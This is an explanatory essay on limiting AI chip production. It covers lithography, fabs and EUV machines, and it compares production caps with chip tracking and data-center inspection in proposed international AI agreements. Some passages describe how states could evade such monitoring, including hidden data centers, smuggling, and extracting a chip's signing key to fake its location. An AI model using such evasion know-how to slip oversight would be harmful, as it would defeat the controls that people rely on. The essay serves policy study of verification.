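# Limits on chip factories and lithography machines as AI restrictions that can be checked from outside

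## How AI chips are made and what a production limit would restrict

A production limit on AI chips, proposed for international agreements on AI, would cap the factories, machines or output that supply advanced AI with computing power. Most proposals for such agreements focus on a later stage, the data centers where companies run many thousands of chips together to train and operate AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven would post inspectors where the chips run. Two would both cap chip production and restrict exports of the equipment that chip factories need.

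A production limit is attractive because only a handful of factories and suppliers can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas the chips themselves number in the millions and are small enough to carry in a bag. A state that distrusts its rivals might therefore check the limit using satellite images and trade records, without needing permission to enter another country's territory. Whether that would work depends on what the agreement counts, and the options for what to count depend on how the chips are made.

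### From wafer to data center

An AI accelerator is a processor for the repetitive arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. It owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) and, like most of its competitors, sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Its newest fabs are leading-edge, meaning they use the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production at the time.

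Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest suppliers. The fab builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating a cycle that the Dutch lithography company ASML describes in its 2025 annual report (ASML's *Strategic report*). Machines deposit a film of material and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern from a mask, a kind of stencil, onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the material it leaves bare. For some layers, a beam of ions also alters the silicon's electrical properties. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

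ASML leads in lithography. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply most of the machines for etching and deposition. When the last layer is complete, electrical probes test the circuits, mostly on equipment from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips. The share of chips that work is called the yield.

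An AI processor with only ordinary memory would spend much of its time waiting for data. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory chips come from separate fabs, but the most advanced of these also use ASML's best machines, so a limit on the machines would restrict memory as well as processors.

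Advanced packaging joins processors and HBM into one unit. TSMC dominates here too, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. After a final test, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the accelerators into servers. The servers go to data centers, and the largest of these belong to American companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

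Logic chip production and packaging each have one dominant firm and weaker competitors, but the most advanced form of lithography has only one supplier, which is why so many ideas for a production limit start there.

### Why lithography sets the finest feature size

Finer circuits put more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area, so a chip can do more work for the same electricity. Lithography decides how fine they can be. Deposition and etching act on the whole wafer at once and can only follow the pattern that the light has drawn. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

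feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. Larger lenses or mirrors raise the numerical aperture. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the photoresist and the mask design. Chipmakers try to lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

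Immersion DUV, the older method, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), projected through a layer of water. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that a value above 1 was impossible without it. The physical limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) uses light of 13.5 nanometers. A standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nanometers. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than in immersion DUV, but the aperture is a quarter as large, so the limit is about 3.5 times smaller. A newer generation of machines, High NA EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55.

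| Method | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size at k1 = 0.25 | Feature size at k1 = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 46 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

The last column is the realistic one for EUV, because the resolutions of 13 and 8 nanometers in ASML's *EUV lithography systems* correspond to a k1 of about 0.32. Immersion DUV has had two decades of refinement and works closer to its limit. The names of manufacturing processes are labels for generations and don't match any of these lengths. For example, chipmakers use machines with a resolution of 13 nanometers for what they call a 3-nanometer process.

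Fabs can get around the limit set by the formula with multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. This produces finer features than one exposure allows, but it takes more time and masks and lowers yield. Even in the most advanced chips, EUV prints only the most intricate layers, and DUV machines print the rest. An agreement that also limited DUV machines would close the multi-patterning workaround, but it would affect the production of chips for cars, phones and household goods too.

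### Inside an EUV machine

The light comes from droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometers wide, which a generator shoots through a vacuum at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse vaporizes it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. According to ASML, the machine does this 50,000 times a second. World of Photonics reports that the pulses come from a 30-kilowatt laser system made by the German company Trumpf.

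Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum chamber where a DUV machine uses lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of material, and its makers polish it to a smoothness of less than the thickness of an atom. According to ASML, if a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimeter tall. A collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma, and other mirrors guide it to the mask and then to the wafer, shrinking the mask's pattern on the way. The current standard model, the NXE:3800E, can expose 220 wafers an hour, one layer at a time.

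An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 metric tons and has 100,000 parts, not counting 40,000 bolts and two kilometers of hosing, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). It is shipped in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Prices are less certain. EUV systems brought ASML €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML recognized sales of 48 systems that year, 44 standard and four High NA (ASML's *Financial performance*), at an average of roughly €240 million each. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a price of about $180 million for an NXE:3800E, which therefore looks low. A High NA machine costs about $400 million, Techzine reports. The standard machines may soon cost more. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's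 planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, described planned increases that TSMC, the largest chipmaker, resents.

According to VerWey, ASML reportedly builds only 15 percent of the machine itself. Many of the other parts have a single supplier. The most important of these suppliers is the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole source of ASML's lenses and mirrors. Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can produce, and ASML tells its shareholders that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. ASML could not expand production much without Zeiss expanding too, so under an agreement, a count at one company would serve as a check on the other.

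Chipmakers still depend on ASML after a machine is delivered. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that tin from the droplets gradually dirties the collector mirror, which typically lasts well over a year before technicians swap it for a clean one. ASML's engineers support customers' machines around the clock. In 2025, the company made €8.2 billion, a quarter of its sales, from service and upgrades for all its types of machine.

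### Four things an agreement could limit

An agreement could restrict new fabs, lithography machines, wafer starts or finished AI chips. Each limit requires a different count, and outsiders can do more of the counting for some limits than for others.

National technical means are satellites and other methods a state uses to check on another without entering its territory. The term comes from the arms control treaties of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means. Trade records, a separate source, also do not require the consent of the buyer's government, because export licenses and company accounts come from the seller's side.

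A limit on new fabs would require a count of leading-edge fabs and perhaps of their floor area. Satellites are well suited to monitoring fab construction, since a leading-edge fab is a very large structure that takes years to complete. However, satellite images don't show which manufacturing process a fab uses, and the meaning of "leading-edge" changes every few years. The agreement would need a fixed test, such as a list of named sites or the presence of EUV machines, though satellites could not see the machines inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today to secretly build a fab that makes frontier AI chips, because of the size and complexity such a plant needs. They expect secret construction to become easier if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough.

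A tool cap limits the number of lithography machines of a given kind that are made, transferred or installed. For EUV machines, counts of those made and transferred can start from the records of one company, ASML. ASML (2026) announced capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, with plans to raise each by 30 percent in 2027. Exports of EUV machines and certain immersion DUV machines also need a government license. This makes the tool cap the easiest of the four limits to check without the consent of the state being monitored, provided that ASML and the Dutch government cooperate. Checking whether a machine is installed and running is harder because the machine is inside a fab.

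A fab can increase its output without adding lithography machines, so even a perfect count of machines would not measure capacity. The NXE:3800E exposes 37 percent more wafers an hour than the model before it, and in 2025 ASML upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to the same specification. A cap on the number of machines would therefore have to cover upgrades or be set in wafers per hour.

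Wafer starts are the number of silicon wafers that a fab begins to process in a month, the usual measure of its capacity. A limit on wafer starts is a form of fab cap, as is a limit on new fabs, but it follows actual production more closely. It is also the limit that an outsider can least verify directly, because someone would have to read the fab's own records or watch the production line. An analyst could use the fab's floor area, power supply and number of machines to estimate the most wafers it could start, but not how many it started last month. Leading-edge fabs also make processors for phones and laptops, so a cap on all their wafers would restrict those products too, and a cap on AI wafers alone would require the fab to disclose what it prints on each wafer.

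Finished AI chips come closest to what an agreement would want to limit. Inspectors would have to count the accelerators that leave packaging and testing and weigh them by performance, because a limit on the number of chips alone would encourage manufacturers to make each chip more powerful. The customary unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips are too small for satellites to count as they leave a production line. Sales records can help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. They argue that the industry is concentrated enough to make it feasible to track every new chip from the fab through testing and packaging to its installation. That is plausible where manufacturers cooperate, but a country with its own fabs and packaging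 plants would have to let the trackers in.

### Stock and flow

All four limits act on production and leave existing chips alone. The stock is the number of AI chips that exist at a given date, and the flow is the number that factories make in a given period. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock at year's end = stock at its start + chips made − chips retired

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 20 million chips exist, fabs make 10 million a year, and none wear out. If an agreement freezes production at that rate, the stock still grows to 50 million after three years. If it halts production, the stock stays at 20 million, and the owners can keep using them all.

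A limit on the stock would cap the chips that a country or company may hold, and checking it means finding chips that have already left the factory. A limit on the flow of new chips needs no such search, but it cannot remove computing power that someone already has. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracks all new chips, the search for hidden ones is necessary only once, when the agreement begins.

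Lithography machines also have a stock and a flow. The flow is ASML's deliveries, and the stock is the installed base, meaning all the machines that customers have received and still use. The installed base shrinks very slowly. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. A ban on new EUV machines would therefore leave today's machines running. Chip output would grow more slowly or level off, but the stock of AI chips would keep rising as long as fabs made more AI chips than owners retired.

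## The case for limiting fabs and lithography machines

A production limit leaves existing chips and machines in use, so its value depends on how well governments can control the production of new ones. Supporters think governments can do this because advanced chip production is hard to copy and hard to hide. An online essay from 2012, *Slowing Moore's Law*, had already proposed global regulation of chip fabs as a way to delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. (Moore's law is the decades-long trend toward cheaper and denser chips.) The essay compares fabs to the knot of a bow tie because skills, tools and materials from many places come together in a few plants, which make chips for countless uses.

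### Why a new fab would give years of warning

Few companies can make advanced chips, and the number has fallen as the technology has improved. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites an industry count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometer generation and five at the 22- and 20-nanometer generation. AI chip production is even more concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support.

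Regulation might push production into smaller, scattered plants, but according to the essay, only very large plants make advanced chips affordable. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the chief executive of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put the price of a 7-nanometer fab at $10 to $12 billion. Small plants would also lack the experience that comes from high-volume production, which lowers costs and improves quality. Evaders would therefore get fewer chips at higher prices, so the limit would partly achieve its purpose even when someone broke it. A government that wanted chips badly enough could still pay the higher price.

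Construction on this scale is slow and conspicuous. Intel expected to excavate 875,000 cubic yards of earth for its Fab 42 and to use 45,000 tons of steel and 10.5 million hours of labor, roughly what 5,000 people work in a year. It began building around 2011 and halted the unfinished project in January 2014. A rival watching the site would have had more than two years to react before the fab made any chips.

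A builder also needs lithography machines, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Replacing it would take a long time. VerWey traces EUV research back to the 1980s and describes decades of work by universities, governments and companies in several countries. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, therefore lists control of lithography alone as one option for slowing the buildup of fabs. The main reason for doubt is a project in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype EUV machine, and that the project recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. A prototype is far from many machines running day and night, but ASML's monopoly may not last as long as an agreement meant to run for decades.

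The strongest argument for a production limit is that rivals could notice a new fab years before it changed the balance of computing power. A state that broke the limit this way would have to put up a huge building, obtain and install machines that only one company sells, and then process wafers for up to six months before it had any AI chips. Rivals could notice the violation at any of these stages. A hidden data center gives much less warning, because it becomes useful as soon as it has chips and electricity.

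The warning applies only to new fabs. A state that already has a leading-edge fab could switch production lines from phone processors to AI chips without new construction. Scher and colleagues consider the finished chips easy to tell apart, because AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. But this requires examining the chips themselves, which satellites cannot do.

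### The three problems an agreement must solve

Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most systematic defense of production control. They start from the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, the agreement's authorities must control it. A compute threshold defines "enough". It can be a total number of calculations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), or a processing speed in FLOP per second. Applying the principle means solving three sub-problems:

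- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** no monitored facility may use its chips to violate the agreement.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** all new chips must go to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** authorities must find existing chips outside the regime and bring them under monitoring or dismantle them.

The threshold will probably have to fall over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires, and better hardware fits the same computing power into smaller buildings. New training methods also let chips work together over slower connections. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore look for each policy's "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which the policy stops working.

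They find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden capacity fails first. Satellites can reliably find data centers with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. Preventing escape still works at lower thresholds, because inspectors know where the chips are and monitor each of them. If the monitoring leaves doubts, the authorities can cut the power to the whole facility. A lower threshold does make this method more expensive, since more owners could break the rules.

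Koopmanschap and Barten treat production control as part of the sub-problem of uncontrolled acquisition, which they address by combining chip tracking, transfer controls and fab controls. Transfer controls would deny by default any request to send chips outside the regime. Like chip tracking, they should work even at a low compute threshold, because every chip has its own record, whether a violation would take a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. A hundred chips would be easier to steal in transit, but the method doesn't stop working at any particular cluster size. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since so few plants are involved.

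Fab controls would stop production at any fab that the authorities cannot track, and would deny by default any export of chipmaking equipment outside the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible for some years, but they concede that this is unlikely to last once a falling threshold makes smaller and simpler plants useful.

Koopmanschap and Barten answer their own concession by arguing that even a small covert fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centers that authorities would have to find at the same threshold. They conclude that the search for data centers would fail first, so fab controls would not be the weakest part of the agreement. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen fab controls. Their argument is plausible but thinly supported, because they back their estimates for data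 centers with figures on power and cooling but give no comparable figures for fabs, such as the size of the smallest plant that could make a useful number of AI chips.

They show that governments which control the supply chain could control new AI chips, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They consider only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so they don't show whether a rival could confirm this control from outside.

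### Few proposals limit production

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production limits. They are the draft by Scher and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include Koopmanschap. A third, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, includes fab inspections but no production limits. The other five, all from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart.

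| Proposal | Chip production cap | Export controls on fab equipment | Fab inspections | Chip production tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Aguirre | – | – | – | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – |
| Harack and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes |
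| Scher and Thiergart | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, in which the two proposals with production caps have no fab inspections and the three with fab inspections have no caps. But both proposals with caps would also have fabs inspected or monitored, so the split is not evidence that a cap needs no inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues explicitly call for inspections of fabs and their suppliers, so the table should credit them with fab inspections too. Scher and colleagues would place chip factories under monitoring, although they leave the methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

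### A production limit as part of a treaty

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. This limit on unmonitored chips is so low that diverting a small number of new chips would be enough to exceed it, so control over new chips is essential.

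Under Article VI of the draft treaty, monitoring begins at fabrication and covers logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. It continues through sale and transfer until the chips are in a declared facility. A plant where monitoring is not feasible, or not yet in place, must stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. The producer therefore has to show that a plant can be monitored, and a government that keeps monitors out of a fab loses the right to make AI chips there.

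The draft treaty has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members. Sales of AI chipmaking equipment have no such presumption and, even between members, need the consensus of an Executive Council that includes the United States and China. The council would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment or leaves the treaty. For buyers outside the treaty, the draft presumes denial of both chips and equipment. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rules on the grounds that an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own supply chain with the treaty's approval, and then withdraws.

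The article provides for a cap on output only in its last paragraph, as a power that the council may use. The council could limit total annual production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The purpose is to prevent a breakout, in which a country leaves the treaty and creates superintelligence before others can stop it. A country with a large stockpile of chips could do this faster. Koopmanschap and Barten's table marks the draft as including production caps, but the cap is a reserve measure, and the draft relies mainly on tracking.

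If governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips. Such a ban would be simpler to enforce, but society would lose the benefits of the chips' permitted uses. They also acknowledge that the supply chain is not perfectly narrow, since China has begun to make its own notable AI chips.

### Quotas for chipmakers

Al Ramiah and colleagues make the cap more central. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls, including production quotas, that would let governments stop large training runs. Governments would first define high-performance AI chips by measures such as computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on standard tests. Producers such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would then allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinating through an international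 agreement or an alliance of chip-producing countries. This list of examples omits China, although a rival with its own fabs would be the hardest case for any production limit.

The scheme is modeled on production controls in other industries. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate demand, and the oil producers' group OPEC coordinates its members' output. Governments could likewise adjust chip quotas as risks, demand or stockpiles changed. A chipmaker would need a license to produce above a set level. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its data, it could face fines, lose its license or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

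Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. To check the quotas, national regulators and international inspection teams would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. These checks could show how many AI chips a fab really makes, but inspectors would need far more access than any satellite provides.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would separately track the equipment and materials that a hidden fab would need. Their proposed register includes EUV machines, Zeiss optics, lasers, photomasks, specialty gases and advanced packaging machines. Suppliers would declare their inventories and transfers, and an international body would investigate mismatches. Tracking more than finished lithography machines could help expose a state that tried to assemble a machine from parts or keep an undeclared one running, but every extra item on the register means more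 firms to audit.

### The dry tinder argument

An agreement could instead let the world's computing power grow and restrict only how companies use it. The AI Futures Project proposes this in Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) that if the agreement collapsed, the extra chips would make a sudden race much faster.

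His worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project the estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

- After a hundredfold increase, the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25, so a process that would have taken a year takes about two weeks.
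- After a ten-thousandfold increase, the speed-up is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, and the same process takes less than a day.

These numbers are probably too high. A reader replying to the forum copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps take time regardless of computing power. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't produce that result on the first day. This undermines the claim that a year of progress could fit into a day, but the problem remains because more chips would still speed up work that can run in parallel.

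Davidson sees danger even before an agreement fails. Each side would know that the other could build superintelligence very quickly in secret, and might cheat first out of fear. As computing power spread, more companies and countries could do the same. Plan A relies on deterrence, in which each side can destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats. Davidson argues that this would not be enough, because a country with intact fabs could soon rebuild. The threat would also have to cover fabs, and leaders would hesitate to carry it out because of the economic damage.

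Davidson's alternative is to "ban compute and fab construction" and let AI improve slowly through better software. This has two main drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are likely easier to supervise than smaller models that reason in internal codes humans can't read, so progress through more computing power may be safer. Software also leaks more easily to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but leans toward limiting hardware first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can allow new fabs later, but would struggle to close fabs and data centers that their economies had come to depend on.

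The best reason to limit chip production, even if data center inspections work well, is that a government could later expel the inspectors and use its chips for something they had not permitted. A cap on production would limit how many chips it had. The same concern underlies the reserve power over annual production in the MIRI draft. A ban on new fabs would only partly address this concern, because existing fabs would keep making chips.

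### Who relies on inspectors

None of the eight proposals claims that satellites and trade records would be enough to check a production limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would send inspection teams into fabs. Scher and colleagues provide for physical inspections of declared data centers, continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used, and challenge inspections at suspicious sites. They also encourage the United States and China to gather their own intelligence as a supplement to these measures. They think even a total ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of chip factories, to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other chips.

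Wasil and colleagues distinguish most clearly between remote and on-site checks. They class satellite and infrared detection of chip factories as national technical means, along with customs data and financial intelligence. They list checks on how many chips a factory makes among the methods that need the host country's permission. They also name local chip manufacture as a way to evade customs checks, since chips that never cross a border leave no import record. If a country made its own chips but imported its lithography machines, customs checks would have to cover the machines instead.

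Davidson does not describe how governments would verify a ban on fab construction, and says verification is not his field. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on chip tracking inside the supply chain and, initially, on inspectors with continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities. Anyone arguing for a fab cap that a distrustful rival could check entirely from outside would therefore have to combine parts of these works and go further than any of them does.

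## The case for tracking chips and inspecting data centers instead

If inspectors have to enter chip factories anyway, they could register each AI chip as it leaves the factory instead of checking a cap on output. They could then follow the chip to a data center, keeping a record of who holds it at every stage (a chain of custody), and monitor what its owner does with it.

The argument for tracking is that the danger comes from particular uses of chips. The same chips can read hospital scans or train a model that an agreement forbids. A production cap reduces both uses and does not affect chips that already exist. A government that knows where the chips are and what they compute can stop the forbidden training without disrupting the hospital's work.

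### Why track chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance if each had the means and the will to cheat. They would monitor data centers, but they would locate computing power mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable. Covert data centers may be hard to find, and distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites, lets a cheater use many small ones. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and they come from few suppliers.

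Governments would first establish where all the chips are on some starting date. They would use owners' declarations and inspections to locate existing chips, and could monitor the fabs to count new ones. They would then have to make sure no chip disappears. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, describes two general approaches, controlling the movement of AI hardware and modifying its design.

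Controlling the movement of chips is the low-tech approach. Inspectors visit data centers, count the chips in them and install security cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately.

A chip with modified hardware could prove its location without its owner having to let anyone into the building. Servers around the world would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves that the sender is less than 150 kilometers from the server. However, a government that extracted the chip's secret signing key could have another device answer from the declared location while using the chip elsewhere.

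Both approaches need checks at the fab. If inspectors rely on counting chips, someone has to prevent smuggling between the fab and the data center. If they rely on the chips' replies, someone also has to confirm that each new chip has the agreed security features and resists tampering. Scher and Thiergart add that staff interviews and whistleblower programs could test a government's claims about its chip production. None of these checks limits output, so a fab could double its production without breaking a rule as long as it registered every chip.

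The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year. A register of individual chips would make smuggling harder, but it's unclear by how much. Supporters of a tool cap can fairly reply that lithography machines, which weigh 180 tons, are much harder to smuggle than chips.

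Outsiders can already trace some AI chips. Epoch AI compiles databases of chip sales and imports from financial reports, company disclosures and customs data. It still hasn't identified the owners of about 4.5 million frontier AI chips, but governments could demand customer records that would help to identify them.

### How inspectors could tell what chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose compute accounting. A data center would keep a registry of its work, and inspectors would verify as much of the registry as they can. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

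As an illustration, take the limit of 10^24 FLOP from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

- One chip-hour is 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a forbidden run needs about 700,000 chip-hours.
- A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors could leave almost a tenth of them unexplained.
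- The same site has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If a cheater spread the run over the whole year, inspectors could leave less than 1 percent unexplained.

The accounting therefore must be very accurate, and verifying the registry is difficult. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the work, but only in a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measurements such as power use reveal less, and a determined state could disguise them.

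They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update of one byte per parameter is a terabyte, which takes more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second. A page of text takes less than a millisecond at that speed. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the company's code. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit.

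*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of chips and detecting undeclared ones. Checking declared uses means confirming that models, data and code are what their owner says they are. Undeclared uses could take place in a known data center where some work goes unreported, in a hidden data center, or on a large scattered collection of chips. The proposal covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

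Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use devices attached from outside (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power). The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. They single out national intelligence as a layer that might be feasible without the other side's cooperation, though they are unsure how effective it would be. They list satellite images only among the less robust supplements.

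Chip production also matters to Baker and colleagues because, if an agreement relies on chips to report their own activities, a manufacturer could build in a flaw that falsifies the reports. Inspectors would need to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the agreed design, which is still an open research problem. The problem is worst between countries that make their own chips, such as the United States and China, because each would have to trust reports from the other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that needs no mutually trusted chips. Network taps would record the traffic, and evaluators would check random samples of it on equipment cut off from other networks.

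Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are optimistic about workable agreements but expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. The chip tracking they propose would record each chip at the fab, but armies are unlikely to let a rival keep tracking a chip once it is in a weapon. A production cap would at least include that chip in the total. Harack and colleagues recommend investing early in verification research to reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement.

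### Plan A

Plan A, which Davidson criticizes for letting computing power grow, is the most ambitious proposal based on tracking chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and monitor nearly all chips.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but speaks only for himself, explains its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to licensed data centers. Each side could send auditors to the other's sites. Alexander thinks equipment to monitor the work there could be ready in one to two years.

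Alexander considers new chips the easy part, because all the companies that design and make them are in the United States, China or countries those two strongly influence. The US and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would confirm that the chips went to licensed sites. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he adds that buyers would need permission to resell chips, and that either government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

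Forethought also describes a harsher safeguard in the plan, under which the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China detected a violation, it could stop sending the messages.

Plan A would slow AI through limits on capabilities and algorithms. Companies could train models only up to a ceiling that both governments would raise together. They would also have to publish their research, which would give them less reason to invest in discoveries that rivals can copy. A comment under the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, as conceding that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

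Supporters of production limits trust this part of the plan least. In the same discussion, one reader imagines a small American agency trying to judge whether an Indian company has published enough about a new training method. Other companies copy the method before the agency decides. The reader doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather dismantle the fabs and EUV machines, because governments are better at controlling physical objects.

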